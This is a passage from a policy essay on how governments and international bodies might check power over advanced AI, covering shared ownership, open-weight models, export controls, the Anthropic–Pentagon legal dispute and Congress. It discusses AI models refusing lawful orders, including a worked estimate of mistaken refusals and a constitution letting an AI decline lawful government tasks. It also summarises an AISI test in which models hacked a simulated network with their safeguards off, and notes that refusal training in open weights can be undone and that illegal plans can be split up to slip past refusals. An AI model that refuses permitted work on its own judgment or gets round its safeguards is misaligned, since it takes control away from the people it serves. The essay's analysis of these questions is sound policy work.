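He also argues that wide shareholding would be fairer than an American government project, because Americans are only 4.2 percent of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If Americans owned a national project in equal parts and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. Both are extremely unequal, and with share ownership most poor people would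 get nothing unless a government or charity bought shares for them.

AGI Corp could also separate ownership from control. Bostrom illustrates this with two kinds of shares, one with a single vote per share and the other with 1,000. If only 1 percent of the shares had 1,000 votes, their holders would have 91 percent of all votes, so a few founders could run the company while millions of people owned it. Bostrom says that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely, but he also suggests the 1,000-vote shares as a way to let founders keep control.

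Bostrom's best argument is that the American Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes property, and foreign owners can sue for it. A treaty partner has no such protection if Congress decides to override the treaty. One of his examples is the Black Hills of South Dakota. An 1868 treaty guaranteed them to the Sioux, but the government seized them after miners found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million.

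But the Sioux have refused the money, because they want the land. Shareholders in AGI Corp might feel the same. A court could give them a fair price for their shares years after a president took the company, but they would still have lost their say over the AI.

A government can also take control of a company without changing who owns it. When Lutnick cut off foreign access to Fable and Mythos in June 2026, every foreign investor in Anthropic kept their full stake. Open shareholding would spread the profits from AI more widely than a national project would, but it would do much less to limit what the host government could order the company to do, unless the company's foreign data centers could keep working without permission from Washington.

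Readers on the forum LessWrong also objected that the essay's proposal would reward founders and early investors who had made AI more dangerous. One reply was that governments could tax very large gains heavily, as long as the tax stopped short of confiscation.

### Could the shared body become the danger?

A body strong enough to stop every government from misusing AI might also be strong enough to rule them, a possibility Forethought takes seriously. Whoever governs the first AGI project decides what its AI will obey. If that AI quickly leads to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm every army and prevent anyone else from building a rival. Its governing board would then decide, for a while, what happened to the world, including whether to give any power back.

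An international project would be harder for outsiders to restrain than a company or a national project. A government can send police to a company, and other countries can threaten a national project with war or refuse to sell it chips. But if an international project included most of the strongest democracies and the whole chip industry, few outsiders would have the means to restrain it.

Forethought still prefers such a project to one run by a single government, because if one member country's leader became a dictator, the others could object from inside the project. It also thinks few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a group of them is less likely to choose tyranny than one leader is. This protection depends on the members keeping real power. In MacAskill's plan, the United States could make most decisions alone, so the other members would be a weak check on an American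 president unless the founders' rule and the divided key both worked.

Members could also agree to things that harm everyone else. Nine governments that all feared losing elections might share an interest in using AI to monitor protesters. Nobody outside could overrule them, and their own citizens would struggle to know which government to blame.

An expiry date could limit how long the arrangement lasts. MacAskill would have members replace the interim treaty within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat shows that a powerful country can keep such a promise, but its interim agreements stayed in force for four years after members began negotiating new ones in 1969. Members settled the text in 1971, and it took effect in 1973, after two thirds of them had signed it. During an intelligence explosion, four years could be a very long time. The project would also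 be most powerful in the five years after AGI, just when its members were supposed to give up their privileges. An expiry date would work better if the project's powers lapsed unless members voted to renew them, and if some of those votes belonged to countries that did not benefit from delay.

Forethought also wants each country's voting power to be fixed in advance. If votes depended on population, a country might create millions of digital citizens and outvote the other countries. Fixed votes could become unfair as populations changed, which is one more reason to renegotiate them.

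A narrower mandate would reduce the danger more directly. One proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would have the shared project control only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and leave everything else to companies. Another would create no permanent project. When AI crossed certain thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very short, since Intelsat's founders needed two years to agree on a satellite system for telephone calls, but a temporary conference could hardly become a world government.

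The right to leave is harder to design. It would give countries some protection against a tyrannical majority, but if they could take the weights with them, any member could join, copy the AI and leave. MacAskill's draft treaty does not explain how a member would withdraw. If the key were divided, leaving would protect the project much better than the departing country, because that country would take nothing it could use on its own and would lose its AI trade if it then trained its own frontier model.

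None of these safeguards is convincing on its own if one project could overpower the world, because the people in charge could ignore all of them. They are more useful if AI improves gradually and other countries stay strong enough to object. For that reason, governments should not build a joint project to solve a problem that inspectors could solve. The case for shared ownership is strongest when the likely alternative is a single government with the same power and no partners.

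### What international bodies can do today

No existing international body owns a frontier model or can order a government to stop training one. The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025, but neither has powers like the IAEA's. Both deal only with nonmilitary uses of AI, so they don't cover the decisive military advantage that governments in a race fear most.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarizes research. According to the United Nations, its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company. The United States voted against their appointment. The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to wait (UN News,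 2026).

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments to "discuss international cooperation" and share good practices, according to its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. They talked mostly about unequal access to AI, human rights, children and cooperation.

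These bodies are more like the UN's climate science panel and annual climate conferences than an inspection agency. They could still help, because most countries have no leading AI company and little way to judge what American and Chinese developers tell them. An independent account of the evidence would give these countries more reliable information to use in negotiations. But the AI panel has no right to examine an unreleased model or a secret data center, so it cannot tell them whether a government is breaking a promise.

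Some smaller groups of countries have gone further. Government AI institutes from several countries have tested models together, but depend on developers for access. The European Union comes closest to having an international regulator with real powers. Its AI Office can demand documents from companies that offer advanced models in Europe and fine those that break its rules. EU law exempts AI that is only for military, defense or national security purposes, so even this office could not inspect a secret government project.

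A stronger international body could take a long time to build. Eleven years passed between Baruch's speech and the founding of the IAEA, and the treaty that made its inspections compulsory for most countries did not take effect until 1970. The Global Dialogue will hold its second meeting in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University.

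## Would spreading access to advanced AI keep power in check?

Shared international control requires a treaty, which the most powerful governments may refuse to sign. Distributed access could begin without their agreement. If courts, opposition parties, universities and smaller countries had their own advanced AI, a ruler would not be the only one with it. Whether that would restrain the ruler depends on which of four kinds of access these groups get.

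### Use, weights, compute and a vote

A newspaper with an account at an AI company can use the company's model. If it downloads an open-weight model, it also has the weights and can run the model without anyone's permission. The amount of compute it has determines how many documents it can check. But an account, weights and compute don't give the newspaper a say in whether the company trains a stronger model or sells it to the police.

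| What people get | What they can do with it | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model | Ask it questions and give it work | The developer, or a government that can give the developer orders |
| The model's weights | Run and alter the model in private | Nobody, short of seizing every copy |
| Compute | Run many copies or train new models | Whoever owns the building or controls its power |
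| A say in decisions | Approve or block a training run, a release or a use | Whoever can change the rules or ignore them |

A good model helps people find out what a government is doing, but it doesn't give them the power to stop the government. Legislators have that power, but if they can't test the model themselves, they have to rely on what the people who built it say about it.

Access to advanced AI is a weak check on a government that can end that access. Use of a company's model is the easiest kind of access to spread, but it is also the easiest to lose. For example, a court that relied on the AI model Fable to check the government's evidence would have lost access in June 2026, when a secret government letter in effect withdrew the model worldwide, as Harvard Law Review observed.

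It still has some value, because the public would notice if a president cut off Congress's AI. But the president could instead have the developer give Congress a slightly worse model, and the staff might never notice. Downloaded weights avoid both problems. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that the developer can't change or retire a model that people run themselves, and receives none of their data.

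### Equal tools for the government's overseers

Forethought wants AI companies to share their systems' capabilities with several independent groups, and governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Suppose the opposition to Anna Lorne, the invented prime minister, suspects that her automated tax agency singles out its donors. It wants to examine 200,000 audit files of about 20,000 tokens each (tokens are the pieces of words that models read), or 4 billion tokens in total. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens of work by GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, cost about $46. At that rate the job would cost around $1,800, and the opposition could afford ten times that.

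But tax files are confidential, and Lorne could refuse to hand them over. Equal AI would help only if the law also gave the opposition, or an independent auditor, a right to see the files.

Governments have started by giving access to their own agencies. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes work on using frontier models to defend public networks. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on making the most advanced models widely available covered national security agencies, which answer to him, but not Congress or the courts.

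Legislatures also neglect their own expertise. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995, after Republicans won both houses. A majority that controls the budget can leave the minority without expert help even if the president does nothing.

Since 1975 the British House of Commons has paid for part of the opposition parties' work, under a formula based on the seats and votes they win. A similar formula could entitle each party to a share of computing time, so that ministers would not decide who got it. A determined majority could still change the formula. In 2015 the government planned to cut the payments by 19 percent and dropped the plan only after protests.

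### More than one supplier

Forethought also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several providers, and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. If three companies had each supplied a third of Lorne's robots, her friend could have made only his company's robots secretly loyal to her. Those might still be enough to take the capital, so the other robots would need standing orders to intervene.

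A stricter rule would require models from two suppliers to approve any use of force inside the country. Anyone plotting a coup would then have to corrupt both. The rule would slow the army down, but speed matters less in domestic operations than in missile defense.

Airbus uses a similar idea in its A320 airliner, which has two types of flight-control computer with different processors and separately written software. But separate teams can make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program, which students had written independently. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. AI suppliers may have even more in common, because several of them could build on the same open-weight model. A government that wanted real diversity would have to ask where each supplier's model came from.

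Buying from several suppliers also offers no protection if every robot, whoever made it, openly obeys the prime minister. It therefore defends against hidden loyalties and against one company's control over the state, but not against a commander with too much authority.

In the civil service, an easy first step would be for auditors to use AI models from a different supplier than the agencies they audit. A tax agency's model can't reliably check its own decisions, and neither can another copy of it.

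### Public compute and smaller countries

Without chips, an opposition party or a university can't do much with a model's weights. Amazon's Ergo, an open model released on December 1, 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would take the memory of 14 H100 chips, and running the model would take more memory. A political party could rent that many chips, but it would need far more to check everything an automated government did.

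Public compute would give such groups chips that no AI company owns. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) points to Switzerland's public model, Apertus, whose makers trained it on public supercomputers and released the data and training code along with the weights. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has roughly 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, about one in 2,000 of the frontier chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. That is enough to train a respectable model and study other people's, but not to keep up with the leading companies.

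The government usually owns public compute, so it could also cut off a critic's access. Universities partly solve this problem for research money by having other scientists judge applications. Grants of computing time could work the same way and run for several years, so a minister who disliked a project could not end it immediately.

Most countries can't afford a frontier developer of their own, but they can share supercomputers. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, belongs to the European Union and a group of European countries. The group's members divide their half of the computing time according to what each paid. Countries could share AI compute in the same way, and could jointly hire one team to test foreign models. They would still depend on foreign suppliers, as LUMI does for its AI chips, which come from the American company AMD.

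Open models can also create dependence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese companies give away weights to sell the products around them, much as Huawei did with telephone networks. A country that builds its public services on a free model may need the developer's cloud to run them. After a dispute, it could keep using the weights, unlike Anthropic's foreign customers in June, who could not keep using its models, but it might not get the next version.

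### How far do open models trail?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. Raschka takes an open model's score on a general index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Epoch AI tracks a similar gap with its own index. AISI measured only hacking ability, as did Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

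| Measure | Open model | Distance behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 3 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| General ability, December 3 (Raschka) | Ergo (United States) | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | Best available | 4 months |
| Hacking, July (AISI) | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October (Barry) | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |

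The gap in general capability has not closed steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. Kimi K3, which seemed to have almost caught up in July 2026, was 95 days behind by Raschka's count. AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed from its 2025 range of 6 to 10 months. Barry's later figure is at the top of AISI's new range, but the two used different tests, so this does not show that the gap widened again. CAISI, the American testing center, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

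Whether a gap of a few months matters depends on the job. An auditor who reads tax files needs a model that is good enough for that task, even if the government's model is better. Mozilla, which favors open software, estimates that either kind of model can handle tasks that take a person less than about eight hours. But any gap is a handicap when the job is a contest against the stronger model, as it is for a lawyer who has to find the flaw in an argument the model wrote, or an engineer trying to keep it out of a newspaper's computers.

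Users of an open model also can't be sure whose interests it was designed to serve. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data details that the standard definition of open source requires. Without those details, an opposition party would have a harder time checking that its AI research assistant wasn't designed to serve a foreign government or its own country's government.

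### Models that outsiders have not seen

All these figures compare public releases with each other. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI described its tests of Astra while it was still "an upcoming model" and said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level of hacking ability.

If AI Futures Project is right that developers wait three to nine months to announce a new capability, a three-month gap between public models puts outsiders six months to a year behind the people inside the labs. If AI research went ten times faster, six months would bring as much progress as five years do now.

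The people who most need checking are the ones with the unreleased models, including the companies' executives and, under the American review, officials who get early access. Wide distribution of older models does little to restrain them. Evaluators who work for the legislature or the courts would need the new model when officials get it, both for safety tests and for their own work. Giving a few dozen evaluators access would carry much less risk than publishing the weights.

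### The danger of wider misuse

The main objection to spreading AI is that criminals would get it too. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by AISI on December 1, 2026, provides strong evidence for this worry. It describes how the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded.

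The network, called Zero Energy, belonged to a fictional company that did sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and did not plant a weakness for the models to find. The models started on a machine connected to the network, with no passwords for it. They had to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

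The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and the software lacked security updates from September onward. A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the company's outer machines. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

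However, AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the models. Zorz reports that AISI believes better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the results.

At the median price, attacks on 1,000 networks like this one would cost $168,000, which a criminal gang or a small intelligence service could afford. If open models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra by May or June of 2027. AISI warned in July that past gaps do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. If an open model does, anyone with enough chips could run it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that users can also bypass the safeguards built into such models.

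Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach linked to OpenAI. A critic quoted in the article answers that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. Both points are reasonable, but the critic's is more worrying when models are very capable, because Hugging Face employs far better engineers than most hospitals.

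AISI describes the delay before open models catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. During that delay, a government or company with the closed model also has an advantage over anyone who might want to check its power. A longer delay therefore gives better protection against criminals but weaker protection against a government or company that abuses its power.

Developers could ease this conflict if they could publish models that were good at reading contracts but bad at breaking into networks. This will be difficult because much of hacking is ordinary programming, and AISI finds that people with the weights can often easily undo training to refuse harmful requests.

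### Graded access, and who does the vetting

Companies are trying a compromise that gives trusted users more access than the public. OpenAI offers approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer hacking requests, and the company monitors their use, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Accounts it considers risky get a stricter version. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in a test of attempts to trick it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

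Giving the strongest AI tools only to trusted users makes sense as a defense against crime. A bank's security team can use them to look for holes in its own systems, while a stranger is refused access. It works less well as a check on power, because somebody has to decide who is trustworthy, and a journalist who examines police spyware may look a lot like an attacker.

If the company decides who gets access, it can favor large customers and avoid anyone who might annoy its regulators. If officials decide, as they did for some early users in 2026, they can leave out their opponents. Applicants can't show that officials broke the rules if the rules are secret. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had previewed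 the framework to selected companies and largely excluded smaller and open-source developers.

Robert Oppenheimer's case shows how vetting can go wrong even with a formal hearing. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance after he opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The government admitted that the process was flawed and canceled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

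An independent body could do better if it published its criteria, gave reasons for each refusal and had to answer appeals within weeks. But some institutions should not have to apply. A statute could entitle the legislature, the high courts, the national auditor and each sizable opposition party to the same models that the executive uses, under the same restrictions. They would have to protect those models from theft, and a party that used one to hack its rivals should face prosecution like anyone else. Cutting off their access would be illegal, but they would still be less secure than if they held the weights themselves, because the executive would control the police and the data centers.

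### What can export controls still reach?

A government that fears open models could try to stop their spread with export controls. The United States wrote controls for model weights in January 2025, but exempted open-weight models. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that the exemption also covered closed models weaker than the best open ones, so each release of a better open model would have exempted more closed ones. The government later informally abandoned the rule, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026).

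The exemption had a practical reason. As Tech Policy Press notes, officials can't stop a model from spreading worldwide once its weights are public. The government had similar trouble containing encryption software in the 1990s. It investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally export. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996.

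Controls could work better before a developer publishes a model, while it still has the only copies. But the best open models are Chinese, and American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own work. The First Amendment might also limit what officials can do to control American developers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include speech protections either way.

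Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Officials can't delete copies on private computers, but they can pressure the businesses around the model. They could order American websites to take the weights down, forbid cloud companies to run the model for certain customers, or sanction the developer so that American firms could not pay it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes dropping export controls that don't work and focusing on the firms that provide access to models, which it considers often the best placed to act.

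Export controls on chips can keep a foreign government from running millions of copies of a model, but they would do little to stop a gang that needs only one copy, because it can find the 14 chips required almost anywhere.

In 2026, some administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty as other developers to reduce foreseeable risks. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would end open access by requiring developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse at home.

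A domestic ban would also hurt the people distributed access is meant to help. Newspapers, courts and opposition parties would obey a ban that criminals would ignore, and would then have to rely on American companies' closed models, which the US government has already shown it can switch off.

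## Can courts, legislatures or limits built into AI restrain a government?

A government that buys AI from a company has to accept the company's terms, find another supplier or force the company to change its terms. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, accepted Anthropic's terms for about two years. In early 2026 it tried to find other suppliers and to force Anthropic to change its terms. The dispute that followed is the best evidence so far of how much a supplier, a court or Congress can restrain a government's use of AI.

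### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Officials were allowed to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. They were not allowed to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI chooses a target and attacks it without waiting for a person. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic could neither enforce these two limits technically nor see what the military typed into Claude.

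That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill, and that lawmakers had not anticipated AI when they wrote surveillance law. For example, officials can legally buy location records from data brokers, and AI could combine them into a history of where millions of people have been.

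On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradict each other, since Hegseth could not consistently call Claude too dangerous to use and also too important to do without.

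Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorized this boycott.

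Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose four-page memo had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

By then OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included all of Anthropic's protections and more. Duffy points out in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI could enforce these terms only by ending the contract. A supplier's refusal is a weak check by itself, because the government can keep doing what it wants with another company's model unless every capable supplier refuses.

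### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on nearly every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism protected by the First Amendment. Michael's memo had said the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers had stopped arguing that Anthropic could shut Claude down in the middle of an operation and had conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect.

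Lin also found problems with the procedure. Hegseth had declared that milder measures would not work, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered any. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Differences between the two laws explain part of the disagreement.

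| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What officials must do first | Find that milder measures won't work, and tell Congress which ones they considered | Make a similar finding and give the supplier a chance to respond, though they can delay this in an emergency |
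| Which court ruled | The district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review these decisions |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The appeals court read the second law very broadly. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, writes in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it and denies a function whenever Claude refuses a task, regardless of Anthropic's motives. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

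The judges disagreed about free speech and drew opposite conclusions from the same history. In a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints, Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept buying from it. The Pentagon acted only when the company rejected a contract term, so he concluded that the rejection was the reason. Lin noted that the two limits had also been in place for years, and nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public.

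Lin also had evidence from the government's lawyers, who had written that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, and the refusal to sign cannot fully explain the punishment. Katsas had the easier case to defend, though, because his court was reviewing only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin was also reviewing the boycott and the government-wide ban, under which even a housing finance agency gave up Claude. Those measures are hard to see as an ordinary contract dispute.

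Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at people who deceive the government, and that it did not cover a contractor who openly enforced its own terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and facing a designation.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would grant the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November, and Claude remained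 excluded from military systems.

### Should a supplier have a say?

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. A commander facing a missile attack should not have to wait for an executive's approval. Yet Michael told the court he recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call them for permission to make an exception to the limits.

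Anthropic wanted to be free to refuse to sell a product for uses it considered dangerous. It told the Pentagon that military decisions belong to the government and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier.

These principles conflict less than the two sides' rhetoric suggests. If the Pentagon stops buying Claude, elected officials still set military policy and Anthropic can still refuse. The Pentagon went further because its contractors also use Claude, so canceling its own contract would not remove the model from its systems. That is a fair argument for keeping Claude out of those systems, but it does not justify a boycott by companies whose other work has no connection with the military.

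The conflict would be much sharper if one company had a model far better than all the others. Its refusal could then leave a country less able to defend itself, and the government would have a stronger case for compelling the company to cooperate. The company would also have more power over the government than any contractor should have.

### Power without rules

An American agency that wants to regulate an industry normally publishes a draft rule, takes comments, explains its decision and defends it in court if someone sues. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the Trump administration's June 2026 order on AI relies on broad discretion and is meant to bypass this process. A chokepoint is something a company can't do without, such as permission to export or the right to sell to the government. An official who controls one can tell a company what to do without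 writing a rule.

On June 12, four days after Heath's article appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable and Mythos. The export control law exempts most such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but those cases are harder to win.

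The defense procurement law has a similar gap. If the Pentagon limits disclosure of its reasons for a designation, the law appears to bar courts from reviewing what it did. Lawfare identified several ways around this bar, and Lin did rule on the case.

The Pentagon dispute partly contradicts Heath, because two courts examined the evidence and published their reasons. But Lin ruled six months after Trump's order, and in April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation in the meantime. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the appeals court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in an active war. Anthropic could survive the wait, but a startup with one large government customer might not. Most companies would give in at once, and the courts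 would then have nothing to review.

Officials sometimes need to act faster than rulemaking allows. Under American drug law, the government can ban a dangerous new drug quickly, but the ban expires after two years, or three with an extension, unless officials complete the full process. Congress could put a similar time limit on emergency orders about AI, probably weeks or months.

### What could Congress do in 2027?

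Courts can decide whether Hegseth broke the law, but Congress has to decide what the law should say about AI in war. Duffy argues that companies should not decide this through their terms of service. Lawmakers' main contribution during the standoff was a letter from four senators asking both sides to keep negotiating.

Several bills would have gone further. Three of them show how differently Congress could use its power.

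| Bill | What it would let the government do | What it would stop the government from doing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026) | Nothing new | Killing with autonomous weapons without human authorization, mass surveillance of Americans with AI, and launching nuclear weapons with AI |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, 2025) | Test advanced models before release, and fine developers that skip the tests at least $1 million a day | Nothing |
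| Remote Access Security Act (passed by the House in January 2026) | Control foreigners' access to restricted technology over the internet | Nothing |

Only Slotkin's bill would limit how officials themselves use AI. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also have the Energy Department draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization. A law like this would at least put the government's power in a public statute that Congress could amend. But it could strengthen the executive without protecting anyone from misuse, unless Congress added limits like Slotkin's.

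Bills that have not become law will expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats, who won both houses in November, will then chair every committee and be able to subpoena the Pentagon's contracts and the government's unpublished framework for reviewing models. WilmerHale, a law firm, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. But officials can resist subpoenas for years. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

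Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Limits on military AI have a better chance as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. When Trump vetoed it in December 2020, Congress overrode him within days.

Congress can also refuse to pay for a program. In 2003 it cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. Some of the project's tools survived under other names at the NSA, with secret funding. A ban on AI surveillance might also move the work elsewhere unless inspectors could see classified programs.

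### AI that refuses illegal orders

A legal limit does little if everyone ordered to break it obeys, as the AI agents of Anna Lorne, the invented prime minister, would. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose designing AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when their users tell them to. They call agents that would obey such orders "AI henchmen", and are especially worried about governments using them.

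Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, published in January 2026, that goes beyond obedience to the law. Claude is meant to see itself as one of the many hands that people have traditionally needed to seize power, and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. In less extreme cases, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power fairly, openly and subject to real checks.

These approaches would handle Lorne's tax audits differently. Each audit is lawful, so an AI that checked only for legality would carry them all out. An AI that followed Anthropic's constitution might notice that most of the targets were opposition donors and refuse. The second AI is a better defense against the gradual erosion of democracy, but it also lets a private company use its own idea of fairness to decide which lawful orders a government can carry out. Hegseth objected to something close to this.

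Even a clear rule would produce mistakes. Suppose an army's AI receives a million orders a year, ten of them plainly illegal. It refuses all ten but also wrongly refuses one lawful order in every thousand. Commanders would see about 1,000 mistaken refusals and ten correct ones, and they would have good reason to want refusals turned off. The plotters could also split an illegal plan into tasks that looked harmless, or tell the AI that parliament had asked for the soldiers' protection.

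### Who decides what is legal?

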